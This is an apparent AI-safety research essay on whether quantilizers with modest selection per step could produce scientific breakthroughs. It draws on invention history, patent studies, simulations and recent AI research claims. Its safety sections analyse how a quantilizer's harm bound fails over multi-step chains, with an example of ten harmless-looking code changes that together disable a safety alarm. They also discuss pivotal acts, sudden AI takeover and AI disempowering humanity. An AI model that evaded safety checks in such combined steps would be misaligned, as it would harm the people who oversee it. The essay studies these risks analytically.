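High-pressure engines needed no comparable idea. The German engineer Jacob Leupold had published a design for one in the 1720s. According to research Lemley cites, Watt's patent may have encouraged rivals to revive this apparently obsolete approach, because they could use it without infringing. Lemley also credits these engines with making steam practical. That understates Watt's contribution, since his firm had sold several hundred engines by 1800, but steam locomotives did depend on high pressure.

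### The light bulb

More people contributed to the light bulb. In the early 1800s, the English chemist Humphry Davy showed that electricity could produce light, either as an arc between two pieces of carbon or by heating a strip of metal until it glowed. An arc was far too bright for a living room. A glowing strip, or filament, was more suitable, but metals tended to melt and carbon burned up in air. From the 1840s, inventors tried sealing carbon in glass, with little success until Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865 let them remove almost all the air.

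In the 1870s the Americans William Sawyer and Albon Man made a lamp with a filament of carbonized paper, and Joseph Swan developed carbon lamps in England. Thomas Edison began work on similar lamps late in the decade and eventually chose carbonized bamboo for the filament. As Lemley points out, the US Supreme Court later observed that "a large number of persons, in various countries" had been working on such lamps. Swan won a patent case against Edison in England, and the two merged their businesses there. By 1903 another inventor had improved on bamboo with a metal-coated carbon filament, and tungsten replaced carbon soon afterwards.

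Lemley describes Edison's bamboo as one improvement in a long chain and thinks Edison's main talent was for manufacturing and selling. Lemley passes over Edison's other technical contribution, a filament with high resistance. The power a lamp uses is I²R, where I is the current and R is the lamp's resistance. A 100-watt lamp needs 10 amperes if its resistance is 1 ohm, but only 1 ampere if its resistance is 100 ohms. The power lost in the supply wires is also proportional to the square of the current, so the second lamp wastes a hundredth as much in the same wires. Edison could therefore afford the copper needed to light a whole district.

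Some prominent British electricians had said that dividing electric current among many small lamps was impractical, so the point was not obvious to everyone. But the physics was more than 30 years old. As with Watt's measurements, the unusual part was asking what kind of lamp an entire network would need.

Edison found the bamboo differently, by trial. He later said that he had tested no fewer than 6,000 plant materials. Picking the best of 6,000 requires about 12.6 bits of selection, nearly twice as many as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 provides in one choice. Edison did not need to recognize bamboo in advance, because his assistants could make the selection through repeated simple tests. They carbonized a fibre, put it in a lamp and timed how long it glowed. If a quantilizer could have narrowed the list to the most promising 1%, only 60 materials would have remained to test.

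### Breakthrough patents compared with ordinary ones

Both of these inventions are famous, and larger samples depend less on a historian's choice of example. Lemley cites a study of 157 inventions as evidence that inventors mostly extend existing knowledge, but only 74 of the 157 were breakthroughs. The other 83 were included for comparison.

Schoenmakers and Duysters (2010), in *The technological origins of radical inventions*, started with 300,119 applications to the European Patent Office from 1989 to 1993. They called a patent radical if it received at least 20 citations from later patents within five years, and only 96 did. They drew 96 others at random and in both groups kept only the patents for which they had enough information about the company.

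| Average per patent | Radical | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patents cited | 2.55 | 1.27 |
| Technical sectors those patents came from | 1.18 | 0.75 |

Schoenmakers and Duysters conclude that radical inventions depend more on existing knowledge than ordinary ones do, and that they combine more fields. The radical patents cited more prior work than ordinary patents did, and that work was about 11 months more recent on average and varied more in age. Some scholars had expected radical inventions to build on less prior work because their inventors had started from something new.

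The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds. An average of 0.75 sectors means at least a quarter of the ordinary patents had no recorded sector, presumably because they cited no earlier patents. Most of the radical patents probably drew on a single sector, since their average is 1.18. So part of the gap comes from ordinary patents with no citations rather than from radical inventors connecting distant fields. A crowded field could also produce both results, because patents there have more earlier patents to cite and more later ones to cite them.

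A further problem for premise 3 is that the radical patents were rare despite having ancestors. They made up about one in 3,100 of the original pool (11.6 bits of selection). A new combination of known parts can be very hard to find, just as a winning lottery combination is hard to pick even though each of its numbers is ordinary.

### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr accepts that most inventions are small but thinks a few are different in kind. In 1990 he defined microinventions as "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". In a macroinvention, "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent" appears more or less from nothing. The distinction resembles Kuhn's, and other scholars have compared microinventions to normal science within a technological paradigm.

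Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2020), in *Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, looked for macroinventions and microinventions among the 13,070 patents granted in England from 1700 to 1850. They scored each patent by how often technical and legal publications of the time referred to it, how many modern histories of technology mention it, and how many biographical dictionaries include its inventor. They treated the top 0.5%, about 65 patents, as macroinventions, with Watt's condenser ranked first.

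Microinventions clustered in certain periods and tended to increase when the economy grew, whereas macroinventions occurred at random, as in a Poisson process, so one in a given year made another no more likely the next year. Macroinventions also came earlier. More than half had appeared by 1800, compared with 16% of microinventions. Edmund Cartwright's power loom followed the usual order. It worked, but its defects limited its use until Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts improved it.

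Nuvolari and colleagues interpret the random timing as a sign that luck played a large part, as Mokyr had suggested. But unrelated projects that finish independently would also produce a random pattern, even if each one was long and methodical. And the study's score measures an invention's reputation, not whether it lacked precedents. Watt's condenser has the highest score, yet it improved an engine that had been in use for half a century.

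The inventors' backgrounds also support premise 3. Nuvolari and colleagues found that, of the characteristics they examined, only being an engineer made a macroinvention more likely. They did not find the advantage for outsiders proposed by the economic historian Robert Allen, who thought that macroinventions usually came from people outside a trade because they could imagine alternatives that insiders missed. Earlier patenting experience was associated with better patents in general, but not with the very best ones. Unlike the scientific revolutionaries whom Kuhn described as mostly newcomers, the leading inventors of the Industrial Revolution mostly had relevant training.

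Allen and Mokyr also disagreed about what a macroinvention consists of. Mokyr emphasized the original idea, whereas Allen emphasized the expensive work of turning it into a working machine. Watt needed both, since it took more than ten years of experiments after his walk to produce a satisfactory engine. Those experiments were closer to normal science than the idea was, which suggests that even a real leap may be only a small part of a breakthrough, although the rest of the work depends on it.

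### Building complex circuits by chance

A computer experiment can measure how much an intermediate step reduces the difficulty of the next one, which is hard to do from histories. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), by the economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak, simulates inventors who know nothing and combine parts at random. The journal *Complexity* published the work in 2006.

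The technologies in the simulation are logic circuits, which turn input bits (zeros and ones) into output bits. At the start there is only a NAND gate, which has two inputs and gives 0 if both are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any logic circuit from enough NAND gates. The computer also has a list of goals, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. It then repeats these operations:

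1. Draw between two and 12 components at random from the NAND gate, the constants 0 and 1, and the circuits it has kept so far.
2. Wire them together at random.
3. Compare the resulting circuit's outputs with those each goal requires.
4. Keep the circuit as a new component if it comes closer to a goal than any existing circuit, or if it does the same job more cheaply.

Because of the fourth operation, the computer can keep circuits that only partly work. One of these, TECH-712, computed two of the three output bits for adding a pair of two-bit numbers but got the lowest bit wrong. A later circuit combined TECH-712 with extra parts that corrected the error.

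Within 250,000 rounds, various runs produced circuits that could add two four-bit numbers, test whether two four-bit numbers were equal, and combine eight inputs in several ways. Progress came in bursts. Once the computer had found a circuit for "or", which gives 1 if either input is 1, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs. When given a shorter list of goals, all useful for addition, it built an eight-bit adder within 64,000 rounds.

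A random pick is extremely unlikely to hit an eight-bit adder directly. The adder has 16 inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible input patterns, and it must give nine output bits for each, or 589,824 bits in all. Each bit could be 0 or 1, so there are 2^589,824 possible functions, and the chance of picking the adder at random is less than 1 in 10^177,554.

This figure exaggerates the difficulty, because random wiring produces simple functions much more often than complicated ones. Seventy-two NAND gates are enough to build an eight-bit adder. Connecting that many gates at random would produce one particular design about once in 2^860 attempts. Counting other wirings that do the same job would improve the odds, but probably still leave an exponent in the hundreds, so no blind search could find an adder in one step.

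The computer's success depended on the intermediate goals. One important goal was the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, as each column of a sum requires. When Arthur and Polak removed this goal but kept the others, the computer failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million rounds. Replacing the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size also made the search less successful, and the computer often failed to reach complicated goals that had no regular pattern. Richard Lenski and colleagues found a similar effect in 2003 with self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. When they also rewarded simpler functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved a certain complex function, but none did when they rewarded only that function.

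The steam engine had intermediate goals of this kind. Mine owners would pay for a pump that wasted coal, so Newcomen's engine was useful long before anyone could build a locomotive. The discovery of Mendel's laws had no such goals, and for decades few people wanted a partial answer. But Arthur and Polak already knew how to build an adder when they wrote their list, whereas a researcher facing an unsolved problem has no such list. Their computer could also check every circuit perfectly, while a scientist must often judge a half-finished idea by an unreliable proxy.

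The simulation also leaves out newly discovered natural phenomena as a source of technology. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) explains that people build technologies by putting such phenomena to use as well as by recombining existing technologies. Rearranging NAND gates has no equivalent to discovering that a uranium nucleus can split.

### Sudden jumps in performance

If technology advanced mainly through rare leaps, measures of its performance should often jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps to help judge whether AI progress might be abrupt. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the speed of crossing the Atlantic, the strength of explosives and the ability of chess programs.

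The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. At the previous rate, the increase of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump moderate if it was between ten and 100 years and large if it was at least 100. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend.

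They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, produced by 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them and suggests some reasons:

| Event | Measure that jumped | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | The start of a rapid series of pyramids |
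| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | Isambard Kingdom Brunel's decision to build a giant ship |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of sending a short message | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Germany accepted poor accuracy in exchange for range |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aircraft finally had enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | An unusually valuable crossing and a new theory of design |
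| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | Nuclear fission and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | Rockets finally had enough range |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | A new class of materials |

These jumps are a poor guide to how rare the underlying ideas were. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly the whole way. Once they could, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so thousands of ordinary improvements appeared in the record as one sudden jump. Building the *Great Eastern* took money and ambition more than a new idea, and the ship was a commercial failure.

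Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, show the mismatch in the other direction. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, a kind of material few people had thought to try. This was the surprising discovery, but the temperature was not far above the trend. The big jump came the following year, when other researchers passed 90 kelvin by trying a related ceramic, which was by then a fairly natural experiment.

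Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a leap in both senses. Over about 1,000 years, chemists increased the power of explosives, weight for weight, from roughly half that of TNT to twice that. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Even so, once physicists knew about fission and chain reactions, several countries began to investigate building a bomb.

On average, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. They started from around 90 suggestions, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, according to AI Impacts (2019). Several inventions known as revolutionary produced no clear jump. Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but that trend is very uncertain. Penicillin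 caused no jump in the trend for US syphilis deaths, and neither chess programs nor AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, was ten years ahead of its trend.

However, Grace noticed that the rate of progress often changed sharply. This happened in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. An extraordinary idea could therefore produce only a modest gain at first, if its main effect was to make later gains come faster.

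### Small steps and easy steps

Premise 3 requires each step to be easy enough that modest selection would find it. Basalla's antecedents, patent citations and smooth trends are evidence that steps are usually small, meaning that inventors gradually improve existing devices. A small step is more likely to be easy, but it can still be hard to find. For example, Watt added a single vessel to a familiar engine, which other engineers had not done in the preceding half century.

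Steps seem to be easy when people already know what to look for and can tell whether they are getting closer, as in Edison's search for a filament, the improvement of Cartwright's loom, and most normal science. Premise 3 is reasonable for work of this kind, but much less secure for steps that change the question or depend on a phenomenon nobody has yet noticed. It is therefore too strong as a claim about *each* step, and a single step that isn't easy can stall a breakthrough.

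Tracing a breakthrough backwards also makes the route look easier than it was. A history of the light bulb mentions bamboo but leaves out nearly all the thousands of plants that failed. Each step looks natural partly because the historian already knows where it leads. A researcher looking for an unknown cure has to guess which intermediate results are worth pursuing, and guessing well is part of what makes each step hard.

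## Working out how much selection the steps add up to

Even if every step of a breakthrough is easy, premise 4 doesn't follow, because easy steps can add up to something very hard to reach. The difficulty depends on whether researchers can tell that a step has worked before they finish the whole project.

### Ten steps of one in a hundred

Suppose a project has ten steps that researchers have to take in order, and each try at a step succeeds one time in 100. Researchers who can tell when a step has succeeded can keep that result and move on to the next step. They need 100 tries per step on average, or about 1,000 for the project. Researchers who can recognize only the finished result have to get all ten steps right in a single try. The chance of that is (1/100)^10, so they need about 10^20 tries, which would take a computer making a billion tries a second more than 3,000 years.

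Between these extremes, the number of tries rises steeply as the checks get further apart:

| Researchers can check their work after | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000 |
| Every two steps | 50,000 |
| Every five steps | 20 billion |
| All ten steps | 10^20 |

The finished chain is equally improbable in every row. Each step takes about 6.6 bits of selection, and bits add when probabilities multiply, so the whole chain takes about 66 bits relative to ordinary output. Checking every step greatly reduces the work needed, but the total selection stays the same.

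This explains how two people can disagree about the same breakthrough. One compares the finished result with ordinary output and sees 66 bits of selection, which looks like far-tail optimization, while the other watches the researchers at work and sees ten choices of 6.6 bits each. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could also make those ten choices if its score ranked the right step above all the others every time.

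The history of technology mostly resembles the first row of the table. Mine owners could see that Newcomen's engine pumped water, and Edison's assistants could time how long a filament glowed. Arthur and Polak's simulated inventors also depended on such checks, since they stopped making progress when an important intermediate goal was missing. These checks are the main reason to think modest selection can produce large results.

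But researchers don't recognize every success. For 34 years, biologists overlooked Mendel's explanation of inheritance. In an informal look at major technologies, AI Impacts noticed that the first version almost always has very little practical value, and that experts often still disagree about what will work when a major advance arrives. A developer who kept only immediately useful results would discard many first versions. If the researchers in the example can't recognize success at one of the ten steps until the next one has also worked, they need about 10,800 tries instead of 1,000.

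The checks also have to be accurate. Suppose one try in 100 succeeds and a check wrongly approves 5% of the failures. It then approves about five failures for every success, so only about one approved result in six is right. If nobody catches the errors later, all ten steps in a chain will be right in about one project in 56 million. If the check wrongly approves only one failure in 1,000, all ten will be right in about 39% of projects.

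### The quantilizer's guarantee over ten steps

For a single choice, a quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Over ten choices, the bound depends on how the harm arises.

Suppose first that harm can depend on the whole sequence of actions. At each step, the quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution would in the same situation. Multiplying these limits over ten steps gives:

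Q(a₁, …, a₁₀) ≤ γ(a₁, …, a₁₀) / q^10

If we multiply both sides by each sequence's hidden cost and sum over all sequences, the expected cost is at most (1/q)^10 times the base distribution's expected cost. With q = 0.01, the multiplier is 10^20, so the guarantee is useless unless the base distribution is almost perfectly safe.

The multiplier can get that large. For example, ten small changes to a program might each be harmless but together switch off a safety alarm. If programmers would make each change in one project out of 100, independently of the others, all ten would occur together in one project out of 10^20. If each change also gets the top score at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will make all ten every time.

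A better decision rule can't remove this problem. Any system that reliably completes the ten-step breakthrough has made a sequence with a base probability of one in 10^20 nearly certain. If that sequence does hidden harm, the system has multiplied the expected harm from it by about 10^20. Quantilizing the whole project in one choice, by ranking complete plans and drawing from the best 1%, would keep the multiplier at 100, but it would complete the breakthrough only once in 10^18 attempts.

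The guarantee is much better if the total harm is the sum of the harm done at each step. Suppose the base distribution's expected harm is at most c at every step, whatever came before. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most c/q per step and 10c/q for the ten-step chain. If c is a one in a million chance of disaster and q = 0.01, the total risk is at most one in 1,000.

With q = 0.01, 10c/q equals 1,000c, which is also the most harm we would expect if ordinary researchers made all 1,000 tries themselves, at up to c per try. So when harm adds up step by step, the system is guaranteed to do no more harm than the ordinary trial and error it replaces could have done.

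The condition "whatever came before" matters because selection takes a project into situations that ordinary researchers seldom reach, where their habits may not be safe. A chemist's usual next move might be harmless with familiar compounds but dangerous after six unusual reactions. If the ordinary risk could reach one in 1,000 at some step, c would have to be one in 1,000, and the bound on the chance of disaster would rise to 100%.

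MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that the quantilizer behaves poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes a series of choices. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. It replaces the arbitrary hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the agent's reward, and describes this as a generalization of repeated games in which costs are independent. The agent then needs to consider only its current situation when choosing an action, but it would have no protection against the ten program changes, whose harm comes from their combination.

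*Recursive Quantilizers II* raises a related problem for a design in which each quantilizer selects the systems that supply the next one's scoring rule and base distribution. The risk is at most c/q in one round, but the bound weakens with each further round until it guarantees nothing. The post considers whether each round might get better at detecting catastrophes. If the first round had a risk of at most 1% and each later round had half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2%. The post finds no convincing argument that the risk would fall fast enough. It warns that a poor scoring rule chosen by chance in one round would corrupt the next, with nothing to correct it.

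Past research has produced both kinds of harm. The risk of laboratory accidents adds up step by step, since each experiment has its own chance of going wrong. Nuclear weapons are an example of the other kind. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in 1938, and other physicists soon found that fission releases more neutrons. These experiments were safe enough to do on a laboratory bench, but they were steps towards a bomb. A guarantee of 10c/q would cover the harm from accidents but not the harm from the bomb.

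### Selection by the research community

The argument from history compares an AI system with the individual researcher who took a step, but many other people did some of the selecting. Supervisors and colleagues steered the researcher towards a promising problem, and funders chose which proposals to pay for. Journals then rejected some of the results, other laboratories failed to reproduce some of the published ones, and customers ignored many inventions that worked.

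These filters can supply a lot of selection. Suppose funders support one proposal in five, journals accept one paper in ten from the resulting work, and one published result in four is useful to someone else. Only one in 200 proposals gets through all three, which is 7.6 bits of selection if the filters choose well. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 supplies 6.6 bits. Real filters make mistakes, so the useful selection would be smaller, but it could still be comparable to what the discoverer contributed.

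The calculation should also include the people who failed. The blog post *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* cites the chemist Clark's first-hand account of the search for rocket propellants in the mid-twentieth century. Researchers tried everything they could get hold of, settled on a few good answers and moved on. Clark concluded that they had worked themselves out of a job. As with Edison's discarded plant fibres, a history of the successful propellants would leave out most of that work.

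An AI system that replaced only the individual researcher could still rely on these filters, but people would limit its speed. If an expert needs a day to judge each of 1,000 tries, the judging takes about four working years. Developers could automate the judging, but the system would then optimize for a proxy for good research, with the risks described by Goodhart's law.

Selection by other people also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes proposals and reviewers choose the best 1% of them. A harmful plan that ranks highly with both the quantilizer and the reviewers could become up to 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.0001. Reviewers who can recognize the harm would make such a plan less likely, but the research community mostly selects for results that are correct, interesting or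 profitable. Drivers bought leaded petrol for decades because it made engines run better, even though lead is poisonous.

### Working to a deadline

About 110 years passed between Papin's model steam engine and the high-pressure engines that could drive vehicles. A developer who wants a breakthrough within a few years has to make attempts faster, make more of them at once, or select more strongly each time.

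Suppose each try in the ten-step example takes a week. The table shows how long the project takes on average if several teams work on the same step at once and all move on when one succeeds.

| Tries per week | Average length of project | Total tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 weeks (19 years) | 1,000 |
| 10 | 105 weeks | 1,050 |
| 100 | 16 weeks | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 10,000 |

Going from one team to 100 saves almost 19 years and requires only about 60% more tries. Beyond 100 teams, adding more helps much less, because the steps must be done in order and the project takes at least ten weeks. If every try carries an ordinary risk of harm, the fastest schedule carries about ten times the total risk of the slowest.

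The table assumes that the tries are independent, but a hundred copies of one AI model may repeat each other's ideas and mistakes. If they produce only 20 distinct ideas a week, the project takes about 55 weeks instead of 16.

Some real projects can go faster because their steps don't depend on each other. Hermann Sprengel's vacuum pump and the carbon filament, for example, developed separately before inventors combined them in the light bulb. When steps do depend on each other, a developer in a hurry has to take larger ones. A system that looked for two steps at a time would need only five rounds, but each would require 13.3 bits of selection instead of 6.6. Setting q to one in 10,000 for each round would raise the step-by-step bound on harm from 1,000c to 50,000c, even if a double step carried no more ordinary risk than a single one.

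### The dispute over powerful cognition

Yudkowsky thinks that some steps in science are too hard for a system that relies on modest selection. In a 2021 discussion, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed about how far AI could get in science through shallow thinking. Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. Yudkowsky said that science has some very shallow steps, many medium ones and "occasional very deep steps", and that it works only when all the pieces are available. One very deep step could therefore stall a project whose other steps were all easy.

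Yudkowsky's main evidence is that many universities publish large numbers of papers but make little progress. He thinks scientists pass on the ability to do real science from mentor to student, and that money and journals can't replace it. The training of Nobel laureates fits this view, though it could also reflect which students the best laboratories admitted. Yudkowsky also considered an AI that might do science by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute" instead of one deep thought an hour. He couldn't rule this out but said it would surprise him. He was speaking in 2021, when GPT-3 was the main example of a language model, so the performance of later systems is better evidence than his intuition.

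Yudkowsky's historical example is weaker. When Ngo suggested that people could build early engines without deep principles, Yudkowsky replied that steam engines didn't work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. But Newcomen's engine was pumping water in 1712, more than a century before Carnot's theory of heat engines. Yudkowsky is right that understanding helped, since Watt's separate condenser came from measuring how much steam the older engine wasted. Ngo granted that some steps need more than tinkering, which could improve spears and ploughs but would never produce relativity.

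Ngo also argued that people will do whatever AI systems can't, which should prevent sudden jumps in AI's impact. If one of the ten steps in the example were too hard for an AI, people could do it and leave the other nine to the AI. This would make the breakthrough possible, but the time people need would limit the benefit. If the hard step took half of the original time, automating the rest perfectly could at most double the speed.

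Yudkowsky has a second argument, which applies even if every step is easy. In his list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), published by MIRI, he argues that developers need an AI strong enough for a "pivotal use", a task that stops anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. To show how powerful the AI must be, he gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he doesn't recommend it. He expects five other developers to have an AI capable of destroying the world within two years of the first. He says "you don't get 1000 failed tries", because other people would notice the attempts. So a system that needs about 1,000 tries for ten steps couldn't do a task like that.

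In the same list, Yudkowsky says that science usually has unlimited time and retries. He therefore accepts much of the argument from history for ordinary science but denies that it applies to a pivotal use. His objection is strong for a secret project against opponents but much weaker for curing a disease, where researchers can fail many times and publish what they learn.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that progress will depend on a few great leaps. In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, he argues that, according to a vast literature, most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. An unusually large improvement could put one AI team far ahead of the others, but he sees little reason to expect one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he thinks intelligence also improves through many little things, because organisms and industrial economies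 do. He reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that culture and language came from several modest changes to the brain.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson also points out that the fear of a sudden AI takeover, or "foom", assumes a lot. An AI would have to find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method, and that works across a wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude of improvement.

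Yudkowsky replies that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that culture or language may have been one for humans. He expects the history of AI to contain some too. Even if Hanson is right that most value comes from small innovations, those can depend on a rare larger one. Cartwright's power loom was of limited use until other people improved it, so most of its value came from their improvements, but they needed a power loom to start from.

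Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, comes closest to defending premise 4. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects early transformative AI systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. He thinks AI will usefully generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also thinks no single pivotal act is necessary, because aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as speeding up safety research and demonstrating the risks of unaligned AI.

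The ten-step example depends most on Christiano's claim that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. If he is right, researchers can keep each successful step, and about 1,000 tries are enough. The claim is plausible for a proof or a circuit but less so for judging which results matter, as the neglect of Mendel's ratios shows.

Christiano also criticizes Yudkowsky's knowledge of how research works. He cites Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012. One failed prediction is weak evidence about a general theory of science. The history of discovery supports Christiano's view of research better than his post does, because the post states most of his disagreements without argument.

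### Feasible work and safe work

If the steps are easy to find and check, modest selection may be enough for important work. This doesn't show that the work is safe, because the evidence comes from checking whether each step succeeded. Christiano accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time.

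Taylor's quantilizer addresses safety directly, but only relative to the base distribution. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an AI that could lower cancer rates by increasing deaths from another terminal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan if people would almost never propose it. It is also unlikely to hand its task to an unrestricted maximizer, as long as the base distribution makes doing so very unlikely.

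Developers already do something similar when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. They keep the model close to a base policy, which also limits how much the training can improve it (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024). But a limit on each short action doesn't necessarily limit a long project. A hundred actions in a row, each from the best 1% of what a person would do, can take a project somewhere almost no person would have taken it.

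When the guarantee fails, disaster becomes possible but not necessarily likely. The multiplier of 10^20 applies to whatever harm the base distribution could cause, which could be zero. A system whose only effect on the world is to write proofs for a program to check may be safe even after hundreds of steps, provided that people can use the proofs safely.

Taylor suggests something similar with "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires the quantilizer to have low impact only within a specified domain. Some breakthroughs may fit such restrictions well. A cure for a disease is harder to fit, because researchers have to test it on living things, and knowing how to change a virus or a cell could also help somebody cause harm.

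## Testing the argument on AI research systems

Historical records show who succeeded, but seldom how many people tried or what they had read beforehand. Developers can log every attempt by an AI system, along with its cost and much of what the system had access to. These logs allow a more direct test of premise 4, that a system limited to modest selection per step could do transformative work.

This is still only a partial test, because today's leading research systems are not quantilizers. Their developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning, so an ordinary output from one of them may already be something a person would very rarely produce. Testing these systems can show how often their ordinary attempts succeed and how much selection people add afterwards, but not that a system with Taylor's guarantee would do as well.

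### What a good test needs

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that most evidence about AI and research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, he said that companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't make clear how much mathematicians guided the system or how much of the answer was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies rarely try different models on the same problems.

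The number of failures matters most for the argument from history. If an AI system solved ten problems out of ten, its results needed no selection, but if it solved ten out of 10,000, somebody picked the best thousandth, which takes about 10 bits of information. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which credits the mathematical arguments to its model and part of the manuscript preparation to people. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried. The cost is also unclear. He read $2,000 as the cost of each problem, but the announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives it as the total for all ten.

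Checking that an answer is new can be just as hard. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant he didn't know of a solution.

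A test also needs a standard for what counts as a breakthrough. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, offers one for mathematics in *About FrontierMath*. It calls a problem a "solid result" if a strong researcher would be happy for their typical work to solve problems like it, a "major advance" if people across a broad area such as number theory would take note of the solution, and a "breakthrough" if the typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it.

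### Discoveries that a laboratory had not published

An unpublished discovery can make a good test because its discoverers know the answer, but the model should not have had access to it. In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, which uses copies of its Gemini model to propose hypotheses, criticize them, and rank them by comparing them in pairs. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his group had worked on for about a decade.

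The question concerned pieces of parasitic DNA found in many species of bacteria. They travel inside a shell like that of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and the shell needs a suitable tail to enter a bacterium. Penadés's group had found, but not yet published, that the pieces take tails from different phages, which lets them enter different species. Within two days the system returned five hypotheses and ranked the group's own answer first.

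Penadés asked Google whether the system could have seen his files, and Google said no. But the system did have a 2023 paper from his group showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. The group had assumed that a piece could take a tail only from a phage in the same cell. The system had to do without that assumption and connect published facts. Penadés said that the necessary information was all in print, but scattered.

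This was a routine but useful extension. According to public accounts, the system gave five ranked answers to one question. But Penadés had chosen a question that he knew had a good answer, and his group had done the experiments that confirmed it. The case supports premise 2 of the argument from history, that many people could make a discovery once the earlier steps are in place, because the missing step was small enough for a system to find in two days. We can't tell from one success how often the system would succeed on questions whose answers nobody knows.

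The dispute over prior knowledge is sharper in a case from September 2026. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Working on their own, 950 agents, or copies of the model, picked out 3,500 candidates in 21 hours. Anthropic reports a shortlist of the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

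Cutting 3,500 candidates to 20 takes about 7.5 bits of selection, and picking one takes about 11.8. These figures cover one search, so they leave out any others that led nowhere.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article from The New York Times, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNA molecules associated with them more than a year before the announcement. He says his group used the same experimental data that Anthropic credits its AI with locating. He had uploaded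 drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot access those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

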